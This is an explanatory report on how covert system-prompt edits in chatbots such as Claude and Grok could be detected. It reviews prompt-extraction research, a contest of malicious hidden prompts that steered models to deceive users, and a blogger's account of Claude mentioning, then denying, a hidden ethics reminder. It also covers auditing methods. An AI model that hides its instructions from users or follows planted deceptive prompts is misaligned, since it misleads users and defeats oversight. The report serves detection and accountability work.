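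A change in Claude's behaviour does not prove that the software has added an instruction. In May, Fortune (2026) asked outside experts why Claude had been telling users to go to sleep. Leo Derikiants, who runs an independent AI laboratory, thought a hidden system prompt might be responsible. Liphardt, of the robotics software company OpenMind, thought Claude was reflecting the many books about sleep in its training data. Either explanation would fit the behaviour, and neither man seems to have seen the text that Claude received.

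A comparison within one account gives better evidence. An investigator could hold ten conversations on the same day, include a question on a sensitive subject in five of them, and extract the prompt at the same turn in all ten. A line might then appear in all five conversations with the sensitive question and in none of the others. Chance alone would rarely produce that pattern, as in the earlier comparison of two accounts.

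That result would show that the subject matters, but not why. A model that has just been discussing malware may be more likely to invent a rule about malware when someone asks for its instructions. If the wording were identical in all five copies, it would be less likely that the model had invented the rule. The investigator could also hold the same conversations with the same model through the API, using their own opening prompt. If the line appears there too, the chat app's software probably didn't add it, although the provider may also add text to API requests.

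An investigator can test for instructions that depend on the length of a conversation by keeping the subject constant and asking about instructions at different turns, such as 1, 20 and 40. Using a separate conversation for each turn is safer, because earlier answers about instructions stay in the conversation and may influence later ones. These tests take much longer than asking once in a new chat, which may be why most extractions are of opening prompts.

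Extraction attempts can also fail when the added text is in the conversation, because the text may discourage the model from mentioning it. In the unofficial collection, the ethics reminder ends with a request that Claude avoid mentioning or responding to it directly.

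## Does telling the model to hide an instruction work?

A concealment instruction tells the model not to reveal or mention its whole prompt or a single instruction in it. Many have ordinary purposes, such as keeping the prompt from competitors or stopping the chatbot from confusing people by discussing text they can't see.

Someone who asks about a prompt that contains a hidden line can get four kinds of answer.

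| The model's answer | What the user is likely to conclude | Could a prompt with no hidden line produce the same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to discuss its instructions | The provider keeps its prompt private | Yes |
| Denies having the instruction | No such instruction exists | Yes, and the denial would be true |
| Repeats the prompt but leaves out the hidden line | The extraction worked and found nothing wrong | Yes |
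| Repeats everything | Somebody added the line | Only if the model invented the line |

A copy of the system prompt with one line left out is more misleading than a refusal or a denial, because the extraction appears to have succeeded. The rest of the text may be accurate, and nothing shows that a line is missing. A refusal at least shows the user that the extraction failed. A denial may be false, but users already have reason to doubt what a chatbot claims about itself.

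Such a copy also passes a consistency check if the model leaves out the same line every time. Let r be the chance that the model omits the line on one attempt, given that the prompt contains it. If the attempts are independent and a prompt without the line always gives a clean copy, then after k clean copies

odds that the line exists = earlier odds × r^k

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 1% chance that a prompt contains a hidden line, then extracts the prompt five times without finding one. If the model accidentally omits such a line half the time, the chance falls to about 0.03%. If an instruction to conceal the line makes the model omit it 95% of the time, the chance falls only to about 0.8%, so the five extractions are almost no evidence that the line is absent. Even if the model occasionally reveals the line, the investigator may still miss it. If the model omits the line 90%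 of the time, about nine in ten copies will lack it, and an investigator who keeps whatever most copies agree on will discard the accurate one.

There is no well-documented case of a commercial chatbot leaving out one line because its prompt told it to, although a successful case would be hard to document.

Training affects which answer a user gets. Under Anthropic's published guidance, Claude should generally follow a business's unexplained restrictions if they could plausibly have a legitimate purpose. In the guidance's example, an airline tells Claude not to discuss the weather, and Claude tells a customer who asks that it can't discuss the subject. Claude may also tell users it has received instructions it won't follow. The guidance favours an open refusal over a silent omission, at least in cases like the airline's. But it describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, which may differ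 from what Claude does. An unapproved instruction added by an insider would also reach the model by the same route as an approved one.

### A plain request for secrecy

Refusals often don't last. Zheng and colleagues used JustAsk to question 41 commercial models about their instructions, and 33 answered after a single request. The other eight, mostly OpenAI's GPT models, needed a conversation of several turns. But most of the 41 gave only a general description of how they behave, so an answer didn't necessarily reveal much.

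The researchers also ran a controlled test on four models, using prompts they supplied. Each prompt came in three versions. One had no protection, one ended with a sentence asking the model not to share its configuration with users, and one ended with about 2,500 characters describing known extraction methods and how to refuse them. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt.

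| Model | No protection | Plain request | Description of known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain request cut the score by 6.0% and the longer defence by 18.4%. Grok accounted for almost two-thirds of the total reduction from the plain request, while Claude's score rose slightly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a plain request is ineffective and the longer defence incomplete, because every score stayed above 0.5.

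The first conclusion seems right if the aim is to keep the gist of a prompt secret. The second is less certain, because the prompts were so generic. The paper's example tells the model to be helpful, safe and honest, and to refuse help with crime, weapons and malware. A model that revealed none of this prompt and only described its usual behaviour would produce something similar. If that description scored 0.5, for example, the plain request would have removed about 20% of the similarity that came from the prompt itself, and the longer defence about 60%. Running the same extraction with an empty prompt would measure this baseline.

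An average over a whole prompt can't show whether one guarded sentence stayed hidden. Suppose the score were simply the share of sentences an extraction recovers. A 6% drop could mean that the model left out a few random sentences each time. It could also mean that the model repeated 16 of 17 sentences and always hid the one that mattered, in which case the instruction to hide it worked completely. JustAsk's test wasn't designed to look for this, because the protective text covered the entire prompt.

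An earlier design came closer to testing this by placing secrets such as API keys in the prompts. The researchers dropped the secrets because they "proved impractical to extract" and because real system prompts rarely contain them. This suggests that a short guarded item can be harder to obtain than the gist of a prompt. The evidence is thin, since the remark appears in an appendix without supporting numbers. A key is also an unusual secret, because a model may refuse to repeat anything that looks like a password, regardless of its prompt.

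A more direct experiment would be to put one sentence in a long prompt, tell the model to hide only that sentence, and count how often it was missing from otherwise complete copies. This would measure r, the chance of omission, for that model and sentence. Anyone with API access to a model could run it.

### Prompts written to stay hidden

Prompts written to deceive users are a harder test. *D-REX* (Krishna, Jones and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants wrote malicious system prompts for fictional products. The prompts had to steer the answers on chosen subjects, leave other answers normal and pass a leakage test, in which someone tried to get the model to reveal them. Over a few weeks, the contest produced 8,162 samples from seven scenarios and seven models.

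In one scenario, a history assistant had to encourage conspiracy theories about sensitive events while answering other questions accurately. In three others, participants could only add text to an existing prompt, roughly the position of an insider who controls one slot in a template. One of these involved a medication adviser and another a program that summarises therapy sessions.

The researchers later reran the prompts and had four language models score the results. They used the lowest of the four scores, which makes the results conservative, although two of the judges were also being tested. Success rates for prompts written for a particular model ranged from 28% for Amazon's Nova Pro to 42% for Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. For 500 prompts drawn at random from the whole contest, they ranged from 0.2% for Nova Pro to 42% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A malicious prompt that works on one model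 may therefore fail on another, but an insider would know which model to write for.

These rates combine several requirements, so they don't measure secrecy alone. Krishna and colleagues scored secrecy separately and report that the models hid their instructions effectively and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so best. An average secrecy score doesn't distinguish a refusal from a denial or a partial copy. The participants were also trying to pass a known test, and an agent like JustAsk might still extract a prompt that passes it, since JustAsk had up to 20 attempts at each commercial model.

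The models' reasoning often revealed more about the hidden instructions than their answers did. In the therapy scenario, the hidden text told the model to cast doubt on the sexual orientation of gay and lesbian clients. For a client with a fear of dogs, the model wrote an ordinary summary that gave no reason for suspicion. But in its reasoning, the model wrote that it was using the ordinary method because the client wasn't gay or lesbian, which revealed the rule even though nothing had triggered it.

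D-REX can't show how often reasoning exposes a hidden instruction, because it counted a sample as a success only if the reasoning reflected the malicious instructions. A model that followed them without mentioning them in its reasoning would have counted as a failure. Users also see the reasoning only if the product displays it.

### The ethics reminder in Claude Opus 4.7

In May 2026, the blogger usize noticed a similar mismatch between reasoning and answer in a real product. *The First Rule of Ethics Reminders* (usize, 2026) describes sending Claude Opus 4.7 the words "How are you?" with the letters reversed, to see whether unusual text would trigger an automatic safeguard. In its displayed reasoning, Claude wrote that an "ethics reminder" seemed to have been triggered, though it found nothing harmful in the message. When usize asked about this in the next message, Claude denied that there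 was any ethics alert.

The same thing happened in another session. When shown a screenshot of its own reasoning, Claude acknowledged mentioning the reminder and began discussing its system prompt, but suggested that it might have imagined the reminder. In a later attempt, Claude wrote in its reasoning that the reminder included an instruction not to make users aware of it. usize then told Claude that it had leaked part of the text, and the chat ended. After that, when usize ran similar tests, usize was switched from Opus 4.7 to an older model, Sonnet 4.

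Hidden instructions would explain all of this, but so would several other things. The version of *The first rule of ethics reminders* posted on the forum LessWrong warns that its observations come from one account, that no one has replicated them in a controlled test, and that there is a real possibility the model invented what it reported.

Claude mentioned the reminder before anyone had asked, which was one of usize's main reasons for taking it seriously. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Claude's system prompt already named the ethics reminder. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), an Indonesian documentation page with the prompts in English, shows the name, but not the reminder's text, in the prompt of 16 April. Claude could have seen an odd message, remembered the name and wrongly assumed that a reminder had arrived.

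The published prompt also shows that Claude would have been wrong to deny that such reminders exist, though it might have been right that none was present when it answered. usize suspected that reminders last for only one turn. If so, the reminder could have been in the first request but not the second. If the software also removed Claude's earlier reasoning, as some chat software does, Claude would have had no record of the reminder.

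The unconfirmed text of the ethics reminder in *Injection Attempts* also includes a request that Claude not mention the reminder, for the ordinary reason that the user can't see it. This matches what usize saw in Claude's reasoning, but the support is weak because both accounts are unconfirmed.

The end of the chat doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's *Our approach to user safety* says that its filters may block a response when detection models flag a prompt as harmful. A filter could have reacted to the scrambled messages usize had been sending, which were designed to look suspicious, rather than to the question about the reminder. If the reminder was real, it belonged to a system that Anthropic had approved and publicly listed, so it is not evidence of an insider's edit.

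### Telling concealment from invention

Without the actual prompt text, an outsider can't tell whether a model is hiding an instruction or has invented one. If Claude first mentions a reminder and then denies it, either statement could be false. Asking the same model more questions doesn't settle this, because the new answers can't be checked either. When usize gave Claude a draft of the blog post, its reasoning again treated the reminder as real, but the draft had already told Claude about it.

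usize also planned to ask about a "reversed text reminder", which almost certainly doesn't exist. If Claude had confirmed that one just as readily, its remarks about the ethics reminder would have been worth very little. The switch to Sonnet 4 prevented the test. Even a clear result would have needed care, because the name of the ethics reminder was in Claude's opening prompt and the invented name was not.

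A better test would keep the opening prompt the same and change only whether a reminder is present. Anthropic publishes that prompt, so an investigator could send the same reversed message to the same model in three ways.

| Where the investigator sends the message | Reminder present? | Result that would support usize's suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | Unknown | The reasoning often mentions a reminder, and Claude then denies it |
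| API, with the published prompt | None from the investigator | The reasoning rarely mentions one |
| API, with the published prompt and a reminder asking for secrecy | Yes, and the investigator knows its text | The same mentions and denials as in the app |

If the published prompt alone led Claude to mention a reminder as often as in the app, the name in the prompt would be enough to explain what usize saw. If Claude openly discussed the investigator's reminder when asked, a secrecy instruction would be a less likely explanation for the denials. The comparison isn't perfect, since the app adds other text and Anthropic could add text to API requests too, but it would be much stronger evidence than one person's conversations. Proving the exact wording would require Anthropic's own record of the request.

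Comparing a model's claims about its instructions with the published prompt isn't enough to verify them. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, noticed that the prompt Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, it described detailed rules for using it, along with further blocks of text that follow the published prompt for whichever features are switched on. Willison concluded that Anthropic had left important parts of the prompt unpublished. The model discussed the unpublished text freely, with no sign of concealment, but an investigator who treated the published prompt as complete would have dismissed an apparently accurate answer as made up.

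### What secrecy gains and what it costs

JustAsk's results suggest that a concealment instruction is poor protection against a persistent investigator. But a covert edit only has to stay hidden from people who look for it, and most users never try to extract a prompt. Many of those who do will stop at the first plausible answer.

Suppose a concealment instruction stops nine out of ten people who would otherwise have extracted and published an edit, which lowers each recipient's chance of exposing it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. Under the earlier formula, the chance of exposure falls from 95% to 26% for an edit that reaches 3,000 users, but it is still about 95% for one that reaches 30,000. In this example, the instruction lets an edit reach ten times as many people at the same risk, but it wouldn't protect an edit sent to millions.

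Secrecy also creates problems for whoever wants it. Once somebody extracts an instruction to hide another line, the edit is hard to pass off as a mistake. Odd behaviour can attract attention too. usize found the ethics reminder less interesting than how far Claude might go to hide it. The backlash against Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards ended the secrecy but not the restriction.

A general request to keep the prompt private is much less suspicious than an order to hide one political instruction, because a company can have good reasons to keep its prompt private. An approved request of this kind, like the one in Grok's prompt in February 2025, may also be useful to an insider, who doesn't need to write a concealment instruction because the existing one covers whatever the insider adds.

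## What can users and researchers detect without the prompt's text?

A covert edit only has an effect if it changes some answers, and anyone can collect those answers without seeing the prompt. The Claude Code user in the plan-mode experiment noticed that his plans had become worse before he knew about the 40-line limit. But chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so an impression like his is weak evidence on its own. Investigators have to show that a difference is larger than this ordinary variation and rule out innocent causes.

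### Matched accounts

Search engines raised the same problem long before chatbots, because they show different people different results without explaining why. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to test for this, first published in 2013. The researchers created accounts that differed in one attribute, sent the same queries from all of them at the same time and compared the results. To test gender, they used one male account, one with the gender "other" and two identical female accounts. The difference between the two female accounts measured how much results varied for reasons other than gender, so only a larger difference between the male and female accounts would be evidence of personalisation.

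The researchers sent 120 queries a day from each account for 30 days. They sent every query to one address at the search company, because its data centres didn't always return the same results. They also waited 11 minutes between queries, because on Google one search could influence the next for about 10 minutes. For example, when they searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google's results for the second search included shops in Hawaii. On a chatbot, the equivalent precautions would be to use the same model and settings, turn off memory and ask each question in a new chat.

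Most of the attributes tested, including age, gender, browser and search history, made no measurable difference. Only the network address and whether the user was logged in did.

The team also studied 300 real users. Whenever one of them sent a query, software sent the same query from two new accounts. The users' results differed from the new accounts' results more often than the two accounts' results differed from each other. From this gap, Hannák and colleagues calculated that personalisation had changed 11.7% of Google results and 15.8% of Bing results on average. These figures are from 2012 and 2013, so they don't describe either search engine today.

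Some of the real users received results for shops in their own areas, even though all their queries reached Google from the same network address. Google probably had location information from their accounts or browsers, which an invented account would have lacked. Similarly, if a covert edit targets the staff of one company, invented accounts may never receive it, and the investigator will need help from someone who works there.

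### How many replies the comparison needs

A chatbot's answers vary, so investigators have to compare how often each account gets a particular answer. Suppose an edit promotes a brand of laptop. Asked for a recommendation, the chatbot names that brand in 30% of replies to an ordinary account and 50% of replies to an account that receives the edit. The number of replies needed from each account is approximately

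n = [z₁√(2m(1 − m)) + z₂√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (q − p)²

Here p is 0.3, q is 0.5 and m is their average, 0.4. The value of z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The result is 93 replies per account.

An investigator who doesn't know which answer has changed will want to test many questions. With 50 independent questions and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.1% for each question. This raises z₁ to 3.29 and the number of replies to 204.

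| Change in how often the answer appears | Replies per account, one question | Replies per account and question, 50 questions | Total for two accounts and 50 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 50% | 93 | 204 | 20,400 |
| 30% to 40% | 356 | 776 | 77,600 |
| 30% to 35% | 1,377 | 2,995 | 299,500 |

Halving the size of the change roughly quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it. A company could collect 20,400 replies through an API, but a volunteer typing into a chat app couldn't collect nearly that many. Almost nobody could detect an edit that changes one answer in twenty.

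Even a clear result shows only that two accounts get different answers. If one account is in Germany and the other in France, the country might explain the difference, but so might an A/B experiment that put the accounts in different groups. Collecting more replies from the same accounts won't separate these explanations, because experiment software usually keeps an account in its group. Adding a second German account helps only if it isn't in the same experiment group as the first.

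The solution is to use several accounts in each country, and four is the smallest number that can meet the usual 5% standard. The clearest possible difference is a perfect split, in which every account in one country names the brand more often than every account in the other. This would happen by chance 10% of the time with three accounts in each country, and 2.9% of the time with four.

The bigger difficulty is that the investigator must guess both the edit's topic and which accounts receive it. An investigator who asks fifty questions about laptops and phones will not find an edit that concerns a politician. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the questions cover the right topic and, independently, a 20% chance that one of the accounts receives the edit. A test that detects the difference 80% of the time then has an 8% chance of finding the edit. Collecting more replies could raise that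 to 10% at most.

### Detecting a change without knowing what changed

Change detection compares the overall statistical pattern of a model's answers with an earlier sample or a trusted copy, which reduces the need to guess which answers an edit will affect. Four recent methods do this in different ways, but published tests on altered prompts exist for only three.

| Method | What its tests changed | What an investigator needs |
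|---|---|---|
| Comparing text features | The model, and one added line in a prompt | Many answers from before and after the change |
| Rank-based uniformity test | The model, and hidden prompts that remove safety rules | A local copy of the model and its approved prompt |
| B3IT | The model only | An earlier sample and an API with a setting that minimises randomness |
| Behavioural fingerprinting | Whole prompts, including reworded copies | Answers produced with the approved prompt |

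#### Comparing features of the text

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) measured simple properties of a model's answers, such as length and how positive they sound. In one experiment, they had Meta's Llama 3 70B write 3,000 fictional book reviews with its ordinary system prompt. They then generated another 3,000 with an added line describing the model as the "darkest and saddest" ever, and a third set with a line describing it as the "brightest and happiest". Both lines began by telling the model to ignore them.

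Software scored each review's sentiment from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive). The researchers compared the sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of reviews in each set at or below every possible score and finds the largest gap between the two shares. Both added lines produced gaps far too large to be chance, although the researchers saw no obvious difference when they read individual reviews.

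The average score fell from 0.584 to 0.420 with the gloomy line and to 0.480 with the cheerful line. Someone who had only the reviews could have shown that something had changed, but would probably have guessed wrong about the cheerful line.

The experiment used more reviews than it needed. For differences of this size, a simple comparison of averages would have an 80% chance of detecting the gloomy line with about 190 reviews per set, and the cheerful line with about 430. But both lines applied to every review. An edit that affects few answers is harder to detect because the other answers dilute its effect. When Dima and colleagues mixed text from two OpenAI models, comparing word counts across 11,000 texts per set usually detected a three-point difference in the mixture but never a two-point difference.

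#### The rank-based uniformity test

A service that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, allows a stricter comparison. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare the service with a local copy that they trust. The test works like this:

1. Choose an ordinary question, such as one from a collection of real conversations. Ask the service once and the local copy 100 times, with the same settings.
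2. Give all 101 answers a score. At each word or word fragment, the local copy has a ranked list of what might come next. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the words in the answer, so an answer full of unlikely words scores high.
3. Find where the service's score falls among the 100 local scores, as a number from 0 to 1. If the service and the local copy behave identically, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range.
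4. Repeat with 100 different questions. The 100 positions should be spread evenly. If they cluster, a standard test (Cramér–von Mises) gives the probability that chance alone would produce so uneven a spread.

The researchers tested this on two small models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, with three hidden system prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules. They varied the share of requests that carried the hidden prompt from none to all. Averaged over that range, the method detected the hidden prompt 86% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt and model. It was much worse at detecting compressed versions of the models. The average detection rate was 39% for a heavily compressed Gemma and about 5% for lightly compressed versions of both models, no better than the false-alarm rate.

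The service receives only 100 questions that look like normal traffic, which makes it harder for a dishonest provider to recognise the test and answer with an unaltered model. Zhu and colleagues caution that they haven't tested the method against a provider that knows exactly how it works.

They also tried it on commercial services. Llama 3.2 3B, as served by the hosting companies Nebius and Novita, differed from the local copy in 96% and 99% of trials, respectively. The results don't identify the cause, which could be a compressed model, different settings or a hidden prompt. There is no evidence that either company did anything improper.

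The hidden prompts in these tests probably changed a large share of answers, whereas a covert edit about one politician would change only a few. If 1% of ordinary questions concern that politician, there is a 37% chance that a random set of 100 includes none of them. Even if the set includes one or two, their answers would barely affect the result. An investigator could ask 100 questions about politicians instead, but would again have to guess the topic. The experiments also cut off each answer after 30 tokens, so they would miss a bias that appears only in a later paragraph.

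The test requires a local copy of the model, so outsiders can't run it on models whose weights are secret, including Claude and GPT-5. Their providers have the weights and could use the test to compare their live service with an approved version.

#### Watching for broken ties

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for changes in a model by asking it questions to which two answers are almost equally likely. A language model scores every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At zero, the model should always pick the token with the highest score. But if two tokens are almost exactly tied for the highest score, tiny variations in the computer's arithmetic can decide between them, so the answer varies even at zero. A slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the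 model picks the same token every time.

To find these inputs, their method, B3IT, sends very short, random inputs at temperature zero, three times each, and keeps those that produce more than one answer. It then picks five and records 50 answers to each as a reference. To check for a change later, it sends each of the five inputs three times and compares the first token of each answer with the reference.

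Fifteen answers, three for each of five inputs, are enough because the test considers the results for all five inputs together. If nothing has changed and an input is evenly split between two tokens, its three answers still have a 25% chance of agreeing. The chance of this happening for all five inputs is only about one in a thousand. If a change has broken all five ties, the three answers for each input will always agree.

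In controlled tests, B3IT achieved an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.90. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed model than to a randomly chosen unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Hourly checks with B3IT would cost $2.20 a year at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The best competing method with the same access would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88.

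Chauvin and colleagues want to detect system prompt changes, among others, and cite the Grok incidents of 2025 as a reason for the work. But in their controlled tests, they altered the models themselves, by further training, deleting weights or adding random noise. They also monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public announcement confirmed one of these, the hosting company Together AI's replacement of Mistral 7B with a different model. These results don't show how well B3IT detects an edited prompt.

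B3IT might detect system prompt edits very well. The model processes the system prompt before it chooses the first token, so an added line about a politician could break a tie between possible first tokens even when the input has nothing to do with politics. If so, B3IT could detect an edit that is always in the prompt without anyone having to guess its topic, which is an advantage over comparing answers.

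The same sensitivity could produce frequent false alarms. OpenAI's API supplies GPT-5 with today's date, so the change of date might break the ties every midnight. Comparing two accounts at the same moment would avoid this, since both would have the same date. But that would be a new use of the method, and researchers would first have to measure how often two accounts with identical prompts appear to differ.

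B3IT also needs control over the temperature, which many APIs provide but consumer chat apps generally don't. Testing through the API wouldn't reveal an edit to the app's prompt. And if the provider's software adds an instruction only when a classifier detects a sensitive subject, a random input is very unlikely to trigger that instruction.

#### Fingerprinting the prompt

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for companies to check whether a competitor has stolen their system prompt. The prompt's owner sends at least 25 questions to the original product, three times each, and converts the answers into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The owner then averages the three embeddings for each question to produce the fingerprint, and sends the same questions to the suspected copy and to a model with an unrelated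 prompt. If the suspected copy's answers are closer to the fingerprint than the other model's answers on most questions, the copy probably uses the stolen prompt.

Across 288,000 responses from four families of models, the choice of prompt explained an average of 24.4% of the variation in output similarity. The figure was 42.9% for mathematical word problems, where prompts can lead to different styles of reasoning, but only 1.7% for a test of general knowledge, where most questions have one right answer. The average AUC was 0.876 when the original and the suspect used the same model and 0.725 when they used different models.

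Adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone could defeat the method on some tasks. When the task was to give a short answer about whether one statement follows from another, the instruction reduced the AUC from 0.978 to 0.547, little better than guessing. On the general-knowledge test, it made almost no difference, with an AUC of 0.863 with the instruction and 0.855 without it.

An auditor could use a fingerprint to check whether a service still behaves as if it had its approved prompt, but the method wasn't designed to find small edits. It still recognised copies that another model had completely rewritten, with an AUC of at least 0.889. That tolerance helps catch people who steal a prompt and reword it, but it also means that a prompt differing from the approved one by a single harmful sentence would probably count as a match. A harmless change of tone, however, might make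 an honest service look as if it had a different prompt.

Chen and colleagues describe the method as a way to verify an existing suspicion rather than discover new ones. An auditor who has the wording of a suspected edit could apply the method more directly by running the model with and without the edit and checking which set of answers is closer to the live service's. This requires access to the same model without the edit.

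### Reading what the software sends

Users don't need statistics if the prompt passes through their own computer. In *cchistory* (2025), the programmer Mario Zechner explains how he recovers the prompts of old versions of Claude Code. He modified the program to save everything it sends to and receives from Anthropic. Then he downloaded each released version, removed the check that stops outdated versions from running, and had each one send the message "hello". The recordings contain the system prompt, the tool descriptions and any text the program adds to the user's first message.

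Piebald's collection shows the separate pieces of text in the program's code. A recording shows which pieces the program combined and how it filled in the blanks. Unlike an extracted prompt, a recording is exact.

The changes Zechner found between versions 1.0.0 and 1.0.67 were mostly routine. For example, Anthropic replaced two long instructions about malicious code with a shorter one that limited Claude to defensive security work, and the new prompt included it twice. He also noticed that Claude was still reluctant to change a project's software licence, and he suspected that Anthropic's servers were responsible. Claude's training could also explain the reluctance, and a recording made on his computer can't show which explanation is right.

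A recording of "hello", like an extraction in a new chat, misses instructions that arrive later in a conversation. A recording of an old version made today may also not match what users had at the time, because the old version will receive current experiment settings if it gets them from Anthropic's servers.

The same approach can work in a web browser. Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for making websites and other designs, on 17 April 2026. In *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat*, Linas Valiukas describes using Chrome's developer tools to record the traffic while Claude Design built a site for him. He recorded 20 requests to the model, each with the same 30,240-character system prompt and descriptions of 55 tools.

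The prompt included an instruction not to reveal it, but Valiukas could read the text in the recording without asking the model. The recording also captured four reminders added during the session, when the conversation had filled 41%, 47%, 54% and 68% of the space available to the model. Someone who extracted the prompt at the start would have missed them. Valiukas warned that other users or requests might trigger features he didn't see.

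Two people can check for differences by recording the same request, made with the same version at the same time. Comparing the recordings line by line would reveal even a one-word difference in the text their computers handled. If the edit is in the prompt from the start, they wouldn't need hundreds of replies or a guess about the topic. Reading the program's code can also reveal rules that apply to other people, as it did with Claude Code's date marker.

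Neither a recording of what the chatbot program sends nor the program's code will show text that the provider's servers may add later. Many chatbots assemble the whole prompt on their servers, so the browser sends only the user's message and there is no prompt to record.

Many APIs report how many tokens the model received, which may offer a clue to hidden text. Chauvin and colleagues excluded from their study some services that counted a single letter as more than 10 input tokens. Ordinary formatting can account for some extra tokens. But if the same request counts as 40 tokens more than it did yesterday, or more on one account than on another, the provider may have added a sentence or two. A provider could leave hidden text out of the count, so an unchanged number doesn't rule out an edit.

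### Accounts, topics and dates

Each of these tests covers only the accounts, topics and dates that the investigator samples. A recording from one laptop doesn't show which prompt the chatbot uses on a colleague's. An audit of 50 questions about consumer products can't rule out an edit about an election, and a test in March can't detect an edit made in April.

Short edits are especially easy to miss. The change to Grok's reply bot in May 2025 lasted several hours. A test that runs once a day has a 25% chance of running during a six-hour edit. Chauvin and colleagues ran their live checks once a day and counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. This approach is sensible for finding replaced models, but it would have excluded an edit as brief as Grok's.

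B3IT is practical to run every hour because each check needs only 15 short answers. The 50-question audit needs 10,200 replies per account to detect a shift from 30% to 50%. Running it daily for a month with ten accounts would take about three million replies and still cover only 50 questions.

Investigators who find nothing should publish that result along with the accounts, questions and dates they tested, so that others can test different ones. Checking every request would require the provider's own records.

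## What would a provider have to disclose or record?

A provider could record the system prompt used for every answer, whereas outsiders can test only a few accounts, topics and dates. Anthropic and xAI already publish some of this text. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reported in *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that they were the only two of eight leading AI companies to publish system prompts for their main chatbots.

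### What Anthropic and xAI publish

Anthropic began publishing system prompts in August 2024. Its index page, *System prompts*, covers the Claude website, desktop apps and mobile apps but not the API. Willison notes that it also omits Claude Code and Claude Cowork, two of the company's agents.

For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that it doesn't publish. Anthropic doesn't explain alongside the published prompt how its software chooses a version when search is off. Because Anthropic acknowledges that other versions exist, an investigator can't treat a difference between an extracted prompt and the published one as a sign of tampering.

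The collection is still useful for following official changes. Anthropic dates its entries, so the page for the model Haiku 4.5 has the original prompt of 15 October 2025 and a revision of 18 January 2026. Willison's software checks the pages once a day and marks what has changed. In September 2026, it highlighted a long new section in the Fable 5.1 prompt about not reproducing song lyrics. An automatic summary also listed the removal of rules against inviting users to keep talking, a change that people can now object to. But Anthropic supplies the dates, and the pages alone can't show whether a new prompt went live on the day listed.

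xAI began its public collection on the code-sharing site GitHub after the unauthorized edit of May 2025. By November, the Future of Life Institute found prompts there for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot on X and the button that explains posts. The collection also included text that xAI places before API customers' own prompts. In that respect, xAI disclosed more than Anthropic.

xAI has sometimes used the collection well. In July 2025, Grok 4 was searching for the opinions of Elon Musk and xAI before giving its own. Willison (2025) links to the published correction, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis instead. That same month, however, xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts on a line that had never appeared in the collection. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, called the company's manual updates "clearly not adequate" and suggested publishing new prompts automatically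 when they go live. His suggestion matters for covert edits too, because an insider who bypasses review is unlikely to upload the evidence by hand.

The updates also became infrequent. On SpaceXAI's GitHub page in autumn 2025, the collection's last update was 2 September, although the company had updated other software as late as 24 October. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page from a service that tracks public code, dated the most recent change to about six months before the end of May 2026. Unless xAI changed none of its prompts in those six months, the public copies were out of date by the end of May. It is unclear whether the company has updated them since.

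| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Claude website and apps | Grok assistant, bot on X, post explanations, text added to API requests |
| Updates | Dated entries for each model | Manual in 2025, with none in the six months to May 2026 |
| Experiments and targeting rules | Acknowledges other versions but doesn't publish them | Templates show feature switches but not experiment groups |
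| Text added later | Names some reminders without giving their text | Leaves the contents of at least one slot unpublished |

xAI has also published program code. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, reports that the company released the code of Grok Build, its command-line coding tool, in July 2026. The day before, users had complained that the tool could upload entire folders to xAI's cloud storage, including one user's passwords and private documents. As with Claude Code's date marker, such code can expose targeting rules in the program itself but not on the company's servers.

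### Why one published prompt isn't enough

A published prompt shows that the provider uses a certain text for some requests. Users who worry about covert edits need to know that the provider never uses any other text, and no number of matching extractions can establish that.

An extracted prompt can also match the published one without being the prompt in use. When one user seemed to have extracted the prompt of Grok 4 Heavy, Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt. A model could also repeat an older published prompt that it learned during training. Investigators should turn off web search before extracting a prompt, and look for details that the published version doesn't contain.

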